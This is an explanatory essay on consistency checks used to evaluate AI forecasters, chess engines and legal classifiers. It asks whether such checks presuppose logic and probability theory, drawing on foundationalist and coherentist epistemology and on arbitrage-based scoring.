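# Whether consistency-based evaluation of AI presupposes a logic and a theory of probability

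## Foundations, coherence and the charge against consistency checks

Consistency-based evaluation tests an AI system by comparing its answers with one another instead of with the truth. Evaluators use it when they have no answer key. Much of the work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can be asked to assign a probability to almost any future event. In reply to separate questions, a model may give the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. Evaluators can detect this error before the election, because only one party can win and the two probabilities add up to 120%.

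Checking whether the two figures conflict does require a rule. They conflict only if we assume that the two parties cannot both win and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1. These assumptions come from the evaluator, the person who designs the test and so chooses its questions, rules and score. They seem harmless, but they bear on a long-standing philosophical disagreement over whether beliefs can justify one another simply by fitting together, or need a base of beliefs that are justified in some other way. Consistency-based evaluation looks like a practical case of justification by fit, but that appearance is misleading if the rules of fit are themselves an undeclared base.

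### What a consistency check is

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat a forecaster as a function F that takes a yes-or-no question and returns a number between 0 and 1. That number is the forecaster's credence, or degree of belief; for a language model it is the probability the model states, or one that somebody reads off its outputs. A consistency check pairs a relation R among questions with a relation S among answers. Whenever some questions stand in R, the forecaster's answers to them should stand in S:

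R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ))

A check's constraint is the rule it enforces. In the negation check, R holds between two questions when one is the negation of the other, and S holds between two answers when they sum to 1, within a small tolerance. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives 0.5 to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 0.7 to "Will someone other than Trump be elected US president?" The answers sum to 1.2, so the model fails. The failure doesn't show whether the model is too confident about Trump, about everyone else, or about both. A pass also means little by itself, because a model passes whether it answers 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, though those forecasts are nearly opposite.

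Negation is one of the paper's ten constraints. Another is that two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. A third is that if one event implies another, the second should get a probability at least as high as the first. Other constraints cover conditional probabilities. For example, the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of P and Q.

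Paleka and colleagues require each rule on the list to be satisfied by every feasible way the questions could turn out. For example, if we write 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, the values for an event and its negation always sum to 1, because exactly one of them happens. The rule must also hold for any correct forecast, meaning one from a model of the world that gets the uncertainty right. Each rule therefore depends on a prior decision about the admissible outcomes, which are the combinations of truth values that the evaluator treats as possible.

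The Trump example shows that this decision can determine whether a model passes the test. If the election never takes place, nobody is elected, and both questions resolve to no. An evaluator who counts this as an admissible outcome has to loosen the constraint from "sums to 1" to "sums to at most 1". Answers of 0.5 and 0.7 fail both versions, but the same answers of 0.3 and 0.5 fail the strict version and pass the loose one. Paleka and colleagues use a language model to discard pairs in which one question does not truly negate the other, which is a sensible precaution but also another judgement by the evaluator.

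Consistency checks are quick to run and widely applicable. Long-range forecasts matter for decisions, but a forecast about 2028 cannot be scored until 2028, when the model that made it will be obsolete. Testing a model on past questions is also difficult, because outsiders often cannot tell whether the answers were in its training data. Some events have no useful past cases; Paleka and colleagues mention questions about pandemics before 2020. And once models forecast better than people, human judgement is of little use for evaluating them. A consistency check requires no known outcomes, past cases or human judgement. Paleka and colleagues also provide 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which anyone can run on a new model the day it appears. A clear failure shows that at least one answer is wrong, because correct forecasts for an event and its negation cannot, for example, sum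 to 1.2.

That last "because" already relies on the constraint. An old puzzle about reasons shows why this might be a problem and why it might not.

### The regress of reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces the regress of justification with an example. Someone predicts that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, then admits to having only a hunch that he has it. The prediction loses whatever justification it seemed to have. In general, a reason E justifies a belief P only if the believer is also justified in believing E. E then needs its own reason, E₁, which needs another, E₂, and so on.

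Such a series can go three ways. It may stop at a belief that is justified, but not by any other belief. It may circle back, so that P is among its own supports. Or it may go on forever, with each reason supported by a new one.

Most philosophers before the twentieth century held that chains of justification end in beliefs that need no further support. They usually defended this view with the regress argument, which rules out the alternatives. A circular chain assumes what it is supposed to support, and a finite mind cannot work through an infinite one. So either nobody is justified in believing anything, or some beliefs are justified without support from others. Infinitists, a small group that includes Peter Klein, deny that an endless chain is a defect, because a person can have an unlimited stock of further reasons available without having gone through them all.

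Foundationalism holds that the series stops at basic beliefs, whose justification does not depend on other beliefs, and that every other justified belief ultimately depends on basic ones. A standard example of a basic belief is a person's belief that they have a headache, which they do not infer from anything. Descartes wanted his foundations to be beyond doubt, but most foundationalists today allow that further evidence can overturn a basic belief.

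One complication bears directly on consistency checks. Suppose the prediction about Fred rests on a short "lifeline" across his palm. This time the reason is true, but the predictor has no grounds for thinking that palm lines have anything to do with length of life. Some philosophers conclude that P gets justification from E only if the believer also has justification for thinking that E makes P probable. On that stronger principle, the links between beliefs need support as well as the beliefs themselves, and every link starts its own regress.

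A constraint is such a link, because it takes the evaluator from "the model answered 0.5 and 0.7" to "at least one of these answers is wrong". Anyone who accepts the stronger principle will therefore want to know what justifies the evaluator in using the constraint. The principle is controversial. Some of its critics are foundationalists, who say that it confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that one has it. On their view, an evaluator might be justified in the verdict without a theory of why the probabilities should sum to 1. This is a fair point about private belief, but it is of limited help to someone who publishes a benchmark, because other people can challenge a published score, and answering them means showing that the link is sound.

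### Coherence as a source of justification

In Laurence BonJour's 1985 version of coherentism, which Erik Olsson describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs that is coherent enough. A single belief is justified by belonging to such a system. BonJour thus rejected the idea that reasons form a chain. Coherentism may look like the view that the chain goes in a circle, but nearly everyone agrees that this would be a poor view, since if someone defends C by B, B by A, and A by C, all three remain as doubtful as they were. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the beliefs to the poles of a tepee, each of which helps to hold up the rest. Critics answer that the poles still lean on one another in a circle, and coherentists reply that this is a fault only if one already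 assumes that support must run one way.

BonJour listed five marks of coherence in a system of beliefs. The system must be logically consistent. It is more coherent the more consistent its probabilities are, and the more numerous and stronger the inferences that connect its beliefs. It is less coherent if it divides into unconnected blocks or contains anomalies it cannot explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* illustrates consistency in probabilities with what is in effect the negation check applied to a person: someone who believes something to degree 0.9 should believe its negation to degree 0.1.

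So coherentists and evaluators who test forecasters draw on some of the same rules, but coherentists also require beliefs to support one another. The beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday do not conflict, but a coherentist would not call them coherent, because they don't support one another. Coherence and incoherence are contraries, like hot and cold, so a set of beliefs can be neither. Consistency checks of the kind Paleka and colleagues run test for conflict, so a forecaster could pass all of them with answers that don't support one another at all.

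It also follows that running a consistency check does not make anyone a coherentist. A foundationalist can agree that conflicting beliefs lack justification, since that claim is about what undermines justification and leaves open where it comes from. The practice starts to look like coherentism when evaluators treat a good consistency score as a positive reason to trust the answers, in a domain where they have little other evidence. The tests are attractive for forecasts about 2028 because they can be used this way, so the comparison is reasonable, but only with coherentism about justification and a fairly thin version of it.

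Coherentism about justification is often confused with the coherence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines the latter as the view that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Coherentism about justification is instead a view about when a belief is properly held, and its modern defenders mostly reject the coherence theory of truth or take no interest in it. An obvious difficulty for the theory of truth is that false propositions can cohere with one another. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces". Evaluators of forecasters do not hold the theory either. For them a forecast comes true when the event happens, and they use consistency as a stand-in because the event has not happened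 yet.

Coherentism about justification faces a version of the coffee-cup problem too. Incompatible systems can be equally coherent, just as the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 were as consistent as those of 0.1 and 0.9. Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience, and Olsson notes that other philosophers then often classify these coherentists as weak foundationalists. The border between the two camps is not sharp, so applying either label to a benchmark requires care.

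### The charge

The charge against consistency-based evaluation is that it cannot rest on coherence alone. It runs as follows.

1. A set of answers is incoherent only relative to some constraint.
2. The evaluator supplies the constraints. They do not come from the answers under test.
3. A test cannot support the constraints it enforces, because each of its verdicts already relies on them.
4. So whatever justifies the constraints lies outside the set of answers whose coherence is in question.

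Anyone who presses the charge will want to add that evaluators are therefore foundationalists, whether they admit it or not.

The step about support is easiest to see with a bad rule. An evaluator might require the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1.2. The model that answered 0.5 and 0.7 would then pass, and a model that answered 0.5 and 0.5 would fail. Scoring ten thousand more pairs by the same rule would not correct it. A long run of failures might make the evaluator suspicious, but the evaluator could not tell from the failures alone whether the models or the rule were at fault. That would take some further belief, perhaps about arithmetic, betting, or how often events happen when models predict them.

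The charge is also most open to dispute over these further beliefs. A constraint from outside the set of answers can still belong to a wider set of beliefs. The evaluator has many beliefs besides those in the test, and they may support the constraint and draw support from it in turn. A coherentist like W. V. Quine would expect this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), Quine held that no belief is immune to revision.

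Still, BonJour's own view gives the charge some support. He required coherence of empirical beliefs but, the Internet Encyclopedia reports, never thought it necessary for a priori ones, those whose justification does not come from experience. Logic and the mathematics of probability are the usual examples of a priori knowledge. If they fall under this exception, then the best-known modern coherentist built his account of coherence on logic and probability whose own justification did not depend on coherence. This does not show that every coherentist has to make the same exception.

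### Russell's objection

Bertrand Russell made the central argument for the charge more than a century ago, in *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He wrote that two propositions are coherent when both may be true, and incoherent when at least one must be false. "This tree is a beech" and "this tree is not a beech" are incoherent, but to know this we must know the law of contradiction, which says that a proposition and its negation cannot both be true. If we test the law itself by supposing it false, nothing rules out the truth of both members of any pair, so nothing conflicts with anything and no belief can fail the test. Russell concluded that the laws of logic are the "skeleton or framework within which the test of coherence applies", and that the test cannot establish them.

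Russell's target was the coherence theory of truth. He opened the chapter by separating the question of what truth is from the question of which beliefs are true, and said he would address only the first. Jamin Asay's *Russell on Truth* places the argument at the end of a series that Russell had been developing for years, mostly against the idealist philosopher Harold Joachim. Throughout the series, Russell objects that coherence theorists must rely on a notion of truth that their theory does not supply. Defenders of the theory can reply that the law of contradiction may itself be true because it coheres with other beliefs, such as the belief that communication would be impossible without it.

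Russell called coherence "often a most important test of truth", provided that a certain amount of truth is already known. He would have approved of running consistency checks on a forecaster, as long as the evaluator did not claim that truth consists in consistency. It would therefore be a mistake to cite him as having refuted the practice. A weaker form of his argument does apply to justification. If the coherence test cannot establish the laws of logic, an evaluator's confidence in those laws cannot come from the test. His requirement that some truth be known beforehand is also close to what the charge alleges.

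Checking forecasts for consistency also requires a larger framework than the one Russell described. The law of contradiction implies that Trump cannot both win and not win, but it doesn't rule out the answers 0.5 and 0.7, because neither is an assertion that he will win or that he will not. To get from "these two events exclude each other" to "the credences in them must not add up to more than 1", an evaluator needs a theory of probability. The evaluator also needs the view that credences ought to obey that theory, which someone could question while accepting every law of logic Russell had in mind.

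### Three meanings of "foundational"

Whether the charge succeeds depends a good deal on what its supporters mean by calling the constraints foundational. The word has at least three uses in this area, and writers can easily switch between them within an argument without noticing.

Some rules are foundational in the sense that the evaluator holds them fixed during a test. Paleka and colleagues, for example, had to decide how large an inconsistency counts as a failure. They set the threshold at the inconsistency of a forecaster who gives the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency, and applied it to every kind of check. They acknowledge that they had to pick something. The threshold is not a first principle, and another team may well set it differently.

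Sometimes people mean that a belief is exempt from revision, so that nothing could lead its holder to abandon it. A logician treats the law of contradiction this way if they would keep it despite any paradox or any discovery in physics.

And sometimes they mean that a belief is justified without support from other beliefs, like the belief that one has a headache. Epistemologists call such a belief basic, and they use "foundationalism" only in this sense.

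A claim can be held fixed in a test, be basic, or be hard to revise without having the other two properties. The 110% line is fixed for the test, but it is open to revision, and any justification it has comes from reasons. A person who looks at a wall and believes that it is red may have a basic belief, but will drop it on learning that the lamp in the room is red. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia, some coherentists give a special role to the propositions that are hardest to dislodge from the web of belief. This is compatible with coherentism, since a belief may be hard to dislodge precisely because so many others support it.

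Given this distinction, the numbered steps establish only that the constraints are fixed while a test is running and that their justification has to come from somewhere other than the answers. To show that the evaluator is committed to foundationalism, one would also have to show that this justification ends in basic beliefs. Evaluators cannot rebut the charge merely by giving an argument for a constraint, because foundationalists can allow a basic belief to have additional support from other beliefs, a possibility that *The Structure of Justification* expressly leaves open. An argument for the rule that probabilities sum to 1 would count against foundationalism only if the rule would have no justification without some such argument.

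## The first checks, for chess, forecasts and bail decisions

Paleka and colleagues took their basic scheme, a relation among questions paired with a relation among answers, from an earlier paper by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Fluri and colleagues wanted to find mistakes in systems that outperform people. Software engineers already had a similar technique, metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody can look up. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and check whether it does. Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to chess, forecasting and law. They measured their violation rates on systems from early 2023, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

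In Fluri and colleagues' version, the constraint applies primarily to the true answers, which must satisfy it whether or not anyone knows them. If a model's answers violate the constraint, at least one of them is therefore wrong. Fluri and colleagues mainly use what they call "hard" constraints, which always hold, so every violation is a real error. They accept that they will miss some errors as a result. Whether a constraint really is hard depends on where it comes from, which differs a good deal between chess, forecasting and bail decisions.

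### Chess

The main system under test was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. It gives each position a number between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and 1, a certain win. Fluri and colleagues checked four constraints:

- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the value of a position that has no pawns and no castling.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces, and whose turn it is, should not change the value for the player to move.
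- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the value.
- Making the move that the engine itself recommends should hardly change the value.

They ran the same tests on Stockfish, another superhuman chess engine. The table gives the share of tests in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than the stated amount.

| Check | Positions | Leela, over 0.05 | Leela, over 0.25 | Stockfish (neural version), over 0.25 |
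|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 2.8% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 4.7% |

The two engines' rates are not directly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily than Leela does. Large failures were rare, but in one master-level game Leela put Black's winning chances at 68%, recommended a move, then put them at 0% after Black played it. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures on this check only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

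The rotation constraint follows from the rules of chess. For example, White might have a king on g1 and a rook on a1 against a black king on e5, with White to move. Rotating the board 180 degrees puts the white king on b8, the rook on h8 and the black king on d4. Every legal move in the first position has a counterpart in the second, so the rook can give check from a5 in the first and from h4 in the second. Matching moves produce positions that are again rotated copies of each other, and this continues until the game ends. Any line of play that ends in checkmate therefore has a rotated counterpart that does too, and we can conclude that the two positions must have the same result with perfect play without knowing which moves are good.

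The rules also limit where the constraint applies. A white pawn on e7 is one step from becoming a queen, but rotating the board puts it on d2, six steps away. Castling is a problem for left-right reflection, because reflection moves the king to a square from which it cannot castle.

This second problem affects a later study. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave similar tests to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six did badly on rotation. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other for no more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the models often declared the rotated positions illegal. For left-right reflection, however, 349 of the 500 original positions had castling rights that their mirror images lacked. Hu and colleagues kept a pair only if Stockfish scored its two positions about equally, so for those 349 pairs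 the constraint rests on an engine's estimate, which is a weaker basis than the rules of the game.

The recommended-move check is also less direct. A position is by definition worth as much as the position after the best move, but the engine may not recommend the best move. A large violation therefore shows that the engine made a mistake either in evaluating one of the two positions or in recommending the move.

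### Forecasts

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 sets of related questions, 1,220 questions in all. They scored each set's inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called a violation strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
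| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation between runs explains only a small part of this. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words, about 6% of the sets showed strong violations, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

The Bayes' rule check requires two probabilities and two conditional probabilities. Suppose a model gives the Republicans a 0.5 chance of winning the presidency, and a 0.6 chance of winning the popular vote if they win the presidency. Multiplying these gives a 0.30 chance of winning both. Suppose it also gives them a 0.4 chance of winning the popular vote, and a 0.9 chance of winning the presidency if they do. That gives a 0.36 chance of winning both. The two products have to be equal because of how probability theory defines conditional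 probability, and this rule can't be derived from knowledge of American elections alone.

This example counts as a strong violation because Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the gap between the products. A gap of just over 0.04 is therefore enough, whereas a negation pair must be off by more than 0.2. That choice partly explains GPT-4's poor results on Bayes' rule in the table. Paleka and colleagues later replaced these separate measures with a single score based on guaranteed betting profit.

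The negation rule also comes from probability theory, together with an assumption about negation that some logicians reject. The paraphrase check also requires judging that two sentences describe the same event. The monotonicity check requires some quantities to move in only one direction over time, so it also depends on facts about what is being counted. Everyone who has climbed Everest by 2028 will also have climbed it by 2032, so the forecast total cannot fall. Likewise, a forecast of the men's 100-metre record should not get slower from one year to the next. That rule almost always holds, but the official record can get slower if officials annul a record after a failed drug test.

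### Bail decisions

One of the two legal experiments used 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A small language model judged whether a state had violated someone's rights, and Fluri and colleagues reworded one fact in the case to see if the verdict changed. Rewording a random fact seldom changed it, but rewording the fact the model gave most weight reversed half of its findings of no violation.

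In the other experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether each of 1,560 defendants should go free before trial, based on a short description of their sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences. The researchers wrote ten variants of each description, five with a worse record and five with a better one. A worse record must never lead to a more favourable decision, and the model violated this constraint for 78 defendants, or 5%.

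Only 10 of the 78 cases were reversals between "yes" and "no". In the other 68, one of the answers was "undecided", although the prompt told the model to choose. Counting these cases as violations requires ranking "undecided" as better for the defendant than "no" and worse than "yes". An evaluator might instead interpret "undecided" as leaving the decision to the judge, and exclude it. The violation rate would then be 0.6%.

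The constraint resembles *a fortiori* reasoning in law. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes the philosopher John Horty's version, in which a court must follow an earlier decision if every difference between the two cases makes the new one at least as strong for the same side. Anyone applying this rule must first decide which side each fact favours, and neither logic nor probability theory can settle that.

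Two versions of a hypothetical bail file describe a 34-year-old man with one earlier conviction. In the first, he is charged with contacting a former partner in breach of a protective order, a misdemeanour in many US states. In the second, he is charged with forging a cheque, a felony. Fluri and colleagues made some cases "worse" by replacing a misdemeanour with a felony. By that standard the second file is worse, so a judge who refuses bail on the first must also refuse it on the second. But a judge might reasonably think that bail decisions should above all protect people in danger. She would then refuse bail for the breach and grant it for the forgery.

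The evaluator could repair the rule by varying only the number of earlier convictions, but a judge might still object in some cases. Suppose a defendant has four old convictions and came to court on time in every case. If the judge mainly worries that he will flee, this history may reassure her more than a blank record would. A defender of the constraint will reply that it holds only with everything else equal, and that attendance is a separate fact. But anyone with a conviction also has a history of attending or missing court, and the descriptions left that history out. Most judges who knew only the number of convictions would probably still count extra ones against a defendant, but this is a judgement about evidence, which further evidence could overturn.

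Fluri and colleagues saw part of this problem. They deliberately changed the question earlier studies had asked, from whether a defendant would reoffend to whether he should get bail. An extra crime might, in some unlikely cases, lower the true probability of reoffending, but granting bail because of extra crimes seemed to them "definitely unfair and illogical". "Unfair" is defensible, since a defendant should not gain from having committed another crime, but "illogical" goes too far. A judge who sets bail purely by risk would be inconsistent if, in one of those unlikely cases, she did *not* release the defendant with the longer record.

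Other researchers have been more open about the status of such rules. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) had already tested simpler models against the rule that more felonies should not lower the predicted risk. They say that users define such properties according to what matters to them. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) propose building similar rules into models as ethical principles. For example, they note that many societies prefer not to punish first-time offenders more harshly than repeat offenders. They grant that reasonable ethical views about the same problem can conflict.

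### What a violation proves

If the constraint is true, Fluri and colleagues validly infer from a violation that there is an error somewhere. The size of the violation also sets a minimum size for the error. If two positions have the same value and the engine's evaluations differ by d, at least one evaluation is off by d/2 or more, because the two errors must add up to at least d. Similarly, if the probabilities given for an event and its negation sum to 1.2, at least one of them is off by 0.1 or more.

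The inference fails when the constraint is false, and the paper contains an example. In one set of supposed paraphrases, one question is whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and another uses "casualties" instead of "deaths". Casualties normally include the wounded, so the second event is more likely than the first, and a careful forecaster would give it a higher probability. The check penalises that forecaster and favours one who overlooked the difference. Fluri and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases by hand and acknowledge that they may have missed some bad ones.

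The inference also requires each question to have a true answer. For a chess position, that answer is a win, a draw or a loss, so an engine that gives 0.3 to a position and 0.3 to its rotated copy passes the check but is wrong about both. Similarly, if the true answer to a forecasting question is whether the event happens, then forecasts of 0.5 for the event and 0.5 for its negation are consistent but both wrong. A violation can reveal a special kind of error only if an event that has not happened yet has a correct probability.

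A bail decision may have no single true answer. Suppose a reasonable judge could hold or release either of two defendants, the second with one more conviction than the first. If a model holds the first and releases the second, each decision is acceptable on its own. The two decisions may well be unfair when compared, but it doesn't follow that either was wrong.

Even a proven error may not be worth correcting. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated another team's symmetry tests on Stockfish and looked for the cause of the failures. They found that transforming the board changes the order in which the engine examines moves, so a search that stops early can reach a different estimate. On randomly generated positions, forcing the same order on both boards removed over 95% of the differences when the engine looked ten half-moves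 ahead, but only about 10% at twenty. When the two evaluations differ, the rules of chess imply that one is wrong. Martin and colleagues still call the behaviour a feature and not a bug, because enforcing symmetry would slow the engine down without making it play better.

### The charge in each domain

In all three domains the justification for the constraint comes from outside the answers, as the charge says. Conceding this matters little for chess, because anyone who asks for the value of a chess position has already accepted the rules. But the evaluator needs logic to derive the symmetry from the rules, so Russell's point about a framework still applies.

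A forecasting question does not commit people to probability theory in the same way. They can understand and answer "Will the Republicans win?" without any view on how their answers to several questions should add up. An evaluator who marks them down because their answers add up to the wrong total needs to justify that requirement. The weaker the justification, the more serious the charge that the evaluation presupposes a theory of probability.

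The complaint about imported premises is strongest in the bail case, because the evaluator relies on a premise that reasonable judges dispute. But the accusation of foundationalism is weakest here, because Fluri and colleagues treated their rule as needing support. They thought of a possible counterexample to the version about reoffending, moved to a question where they found the rule easier to defend, and gave fairness as their reason.

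## Scoring forecasters by the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee

A forecast that gives two rival candidates a combined 110% chance of winning is inconsistent, and so is one that gives a candidate a better chance of winning by five points than of winning at all. It isn't obvious which is worse, and Fluri and colleagues can't compare them because they measure each kind of inconsistency separately. Paleka and colleagues put every kind on one scale by treating a forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculating how much an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits conflicting prices, could be certain of making. This guaranteed profit is zero when the probabilities are consistent.

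They apply the score to ten checks. In the table, F(P) is the forecaster's probability for P, and ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or".

| Check | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase (P and Q equivalent) | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence (P implies Q) | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P ∨ Q) + F(P ∧ Q) |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P ∧ Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
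| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P ∨ Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
| But | F(P ∨ Q) = F(P) + F(¬P ∧ Q) |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P ∧ Q) |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P ∧ Q) = F(P ∧ Q ∧ R) |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given ¬Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

The And and Or checks set limits instead of exact values. If a forecaster gives two events probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both happen must be between 0.3 and 0.6. ExpEvidence ("expected evidence") requires the forecast for P to equal the average of the forecasts for P if Q happens and if Q doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is. All ten constraints follow from the standard axioms of probability and the usual definition of conditional probability.

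### From prices to a score

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, and a bookmaker buys and sells bets at those prices. An arbitrageur can sell the bookmaker one bet that pays $1 if the event happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. The arbitrageur collects $1.20, pays out $1 whatever happens, and keeps $0.20. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the prices. If the bookmaker never changes the prices, the arbitrageur can repeat the trade indefinitely, so even a tiny inconsistency guarantees unlimited profit.

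Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker who adjusts the prices as people trade, an idea they take from the economist Robin Hanson. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the price of an event from q to p earns log p − log q dollars if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't (the logarithms are natural ones). One of these amounts is always negative, so moving a single price is a gamble. But when several questions are related, the gains on some of them may outweigh the losses on others in every admissible outcome. The score is the most that the arbitrageur can secure in this way:

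V = max over new prices p₁, …, pₙ of [ min over admissible outcomes ω of Σᵢ gᵢ(pᵢ, ω) ]

Here gᵢ is the profit on question i under the logarithmic rule. For any set of new prices, the inner part finds the outcome worst for the arbitrageur. The outer part finds the prices that make that worst outcome as good as possible.

For negation the problem has an exact solution. Write a for F(P) and b for 1 − F(¬P), which is the probability of P that the second answer implies. The arbitrageur moves the price of P to p and the price of ¬P to 1 − p. The total profit is 2 log p − log a − log b if P happens, and 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log(1 − b) if it doesn't. Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal. Setting them equal and solving gives

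p = √(ab) / [√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))]

V = −2 log[√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))]

For answers of 0.6 and 0.6, a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and the best new price is 0.5. If the event happens, the arbitrageur loses 0.182 on the first question and gains 0.223 on the second, for a profit of 0.041. If it doesn't happen, the gain is on the first question and the loss is on the second, so the profit is the same. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives about 0.010, so doubling the excess from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the score. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

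The formula for the Cond check has the same form, but a is now F(P) × F(Q given P) and b is F(P ∧ Q). If a is 0.30 and b is 0.36, the score is 0.004 and the forecaster passes. Fluri and colleagues would have called a gap of 0.06 between two products of this kind a strong violation.

The score can also be interpreted without betting. A common measure of accuracy is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. By this measure, a guaranteed profit of 0.041 means that some other set of forecasts would beat the original set by 0.041 in every admissible outcome. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) describes the score this way, as an improvement in the forecasts that an adversary could guarantee. Whether a guaranteed loss of money or accuracy makes a forecaster irrational is a separate question.

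Paleka and colleagues also define a "frequentist" score, which uses statistics instead of betting. It imagines a forecaster who has a perfect simulation of the world, runs it 400 times for each question, and reports how often the event occurred. Because each question gets its own runs, even this forecaster's answers for P and ¬P will seldom sum to exactly 1. The score compares the actual discrepancy with the amount of chance variation that such sampling would produce. For negation it is

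|F(P) + F(¬P) − 1| / √[F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(¬P)(1 − F(¬P)) + 0.001]

A score above 0.129 counts as a failure. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail. The frequentist score assumes that each event has a true probability for the simulation to sample from, but the betting score requires only a list of the possible outcomes.

### What the evaluator decides

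The list of admissible outcomes is itself a choice, and conditional questions show why it matters. "Will the Republicans win the popular vote, given that they win the presidency?" has no natural answer if they lose the presidency. Paleka and colleagues add a third possible resolution, None, for questions whose condition fails, and set the profit on them to zero, as if the market maker had cancelled the trade. The Cond check then has three admissible outcomes: P and Q both happen, P happens without Q, or P doesn't happen and the conditional question resolves to None.

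Another evaluator might resolve the conditional question to "no" when its condition fails. The conditional question would then have the same answer as "Will the Republicans win both?" in every outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to the presidency, 0.6 to the popular vote given the presidency, and 0.3 to both. Under the None rule these answers are consistent and score zero. Under the other rule, 0.6 and 0.3 are two different probabilities for the same event, and the guaranteed profit is 0.095, more than nine times the threshold. The None rule is surely better, because it fits what people mean by a conditional probability, but testing forecasters under either rule would not show this.

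The market maker is also a choice, because the general definition of the score accepts any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they hold. The Brier score, based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is another such rule. If the arbitrageur's profit on each question is the reduction in squared gap, the guaranteed profit for negation is half the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two answers. The table compares the two rules.

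| Answers for P and ¬P | Sum | Logarithmic score | Squared-gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.0050 |
| 0.02 and 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.011 | 0.0008 |

The logarithmic and squared-gap scores are zero for exactly the same pairs, but they penalise other pairs differently. With the threshold set at the score for 0.5 and 0.6, the pair 0.02 and 0.94 fails under the logarithmic rule but would easily pass under squared gaps. Paleka and colleagues defend the logarithmic rule by saying that in many applications it would be counterintuitive to treat 0.5 and 0.6 the same as 0.89 and 0.01. This seems right, since the second pair puts the chance against P at both 11% and 1%. Still, the axioms of probability do not favour either rule. The researchers themselves use the Brier score to measure accuracy, because some of their recorded outcomes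 may be wrong and a logarithmic rule can impose an enormous penalty on a confident forecast wrongly recorded as a miss.

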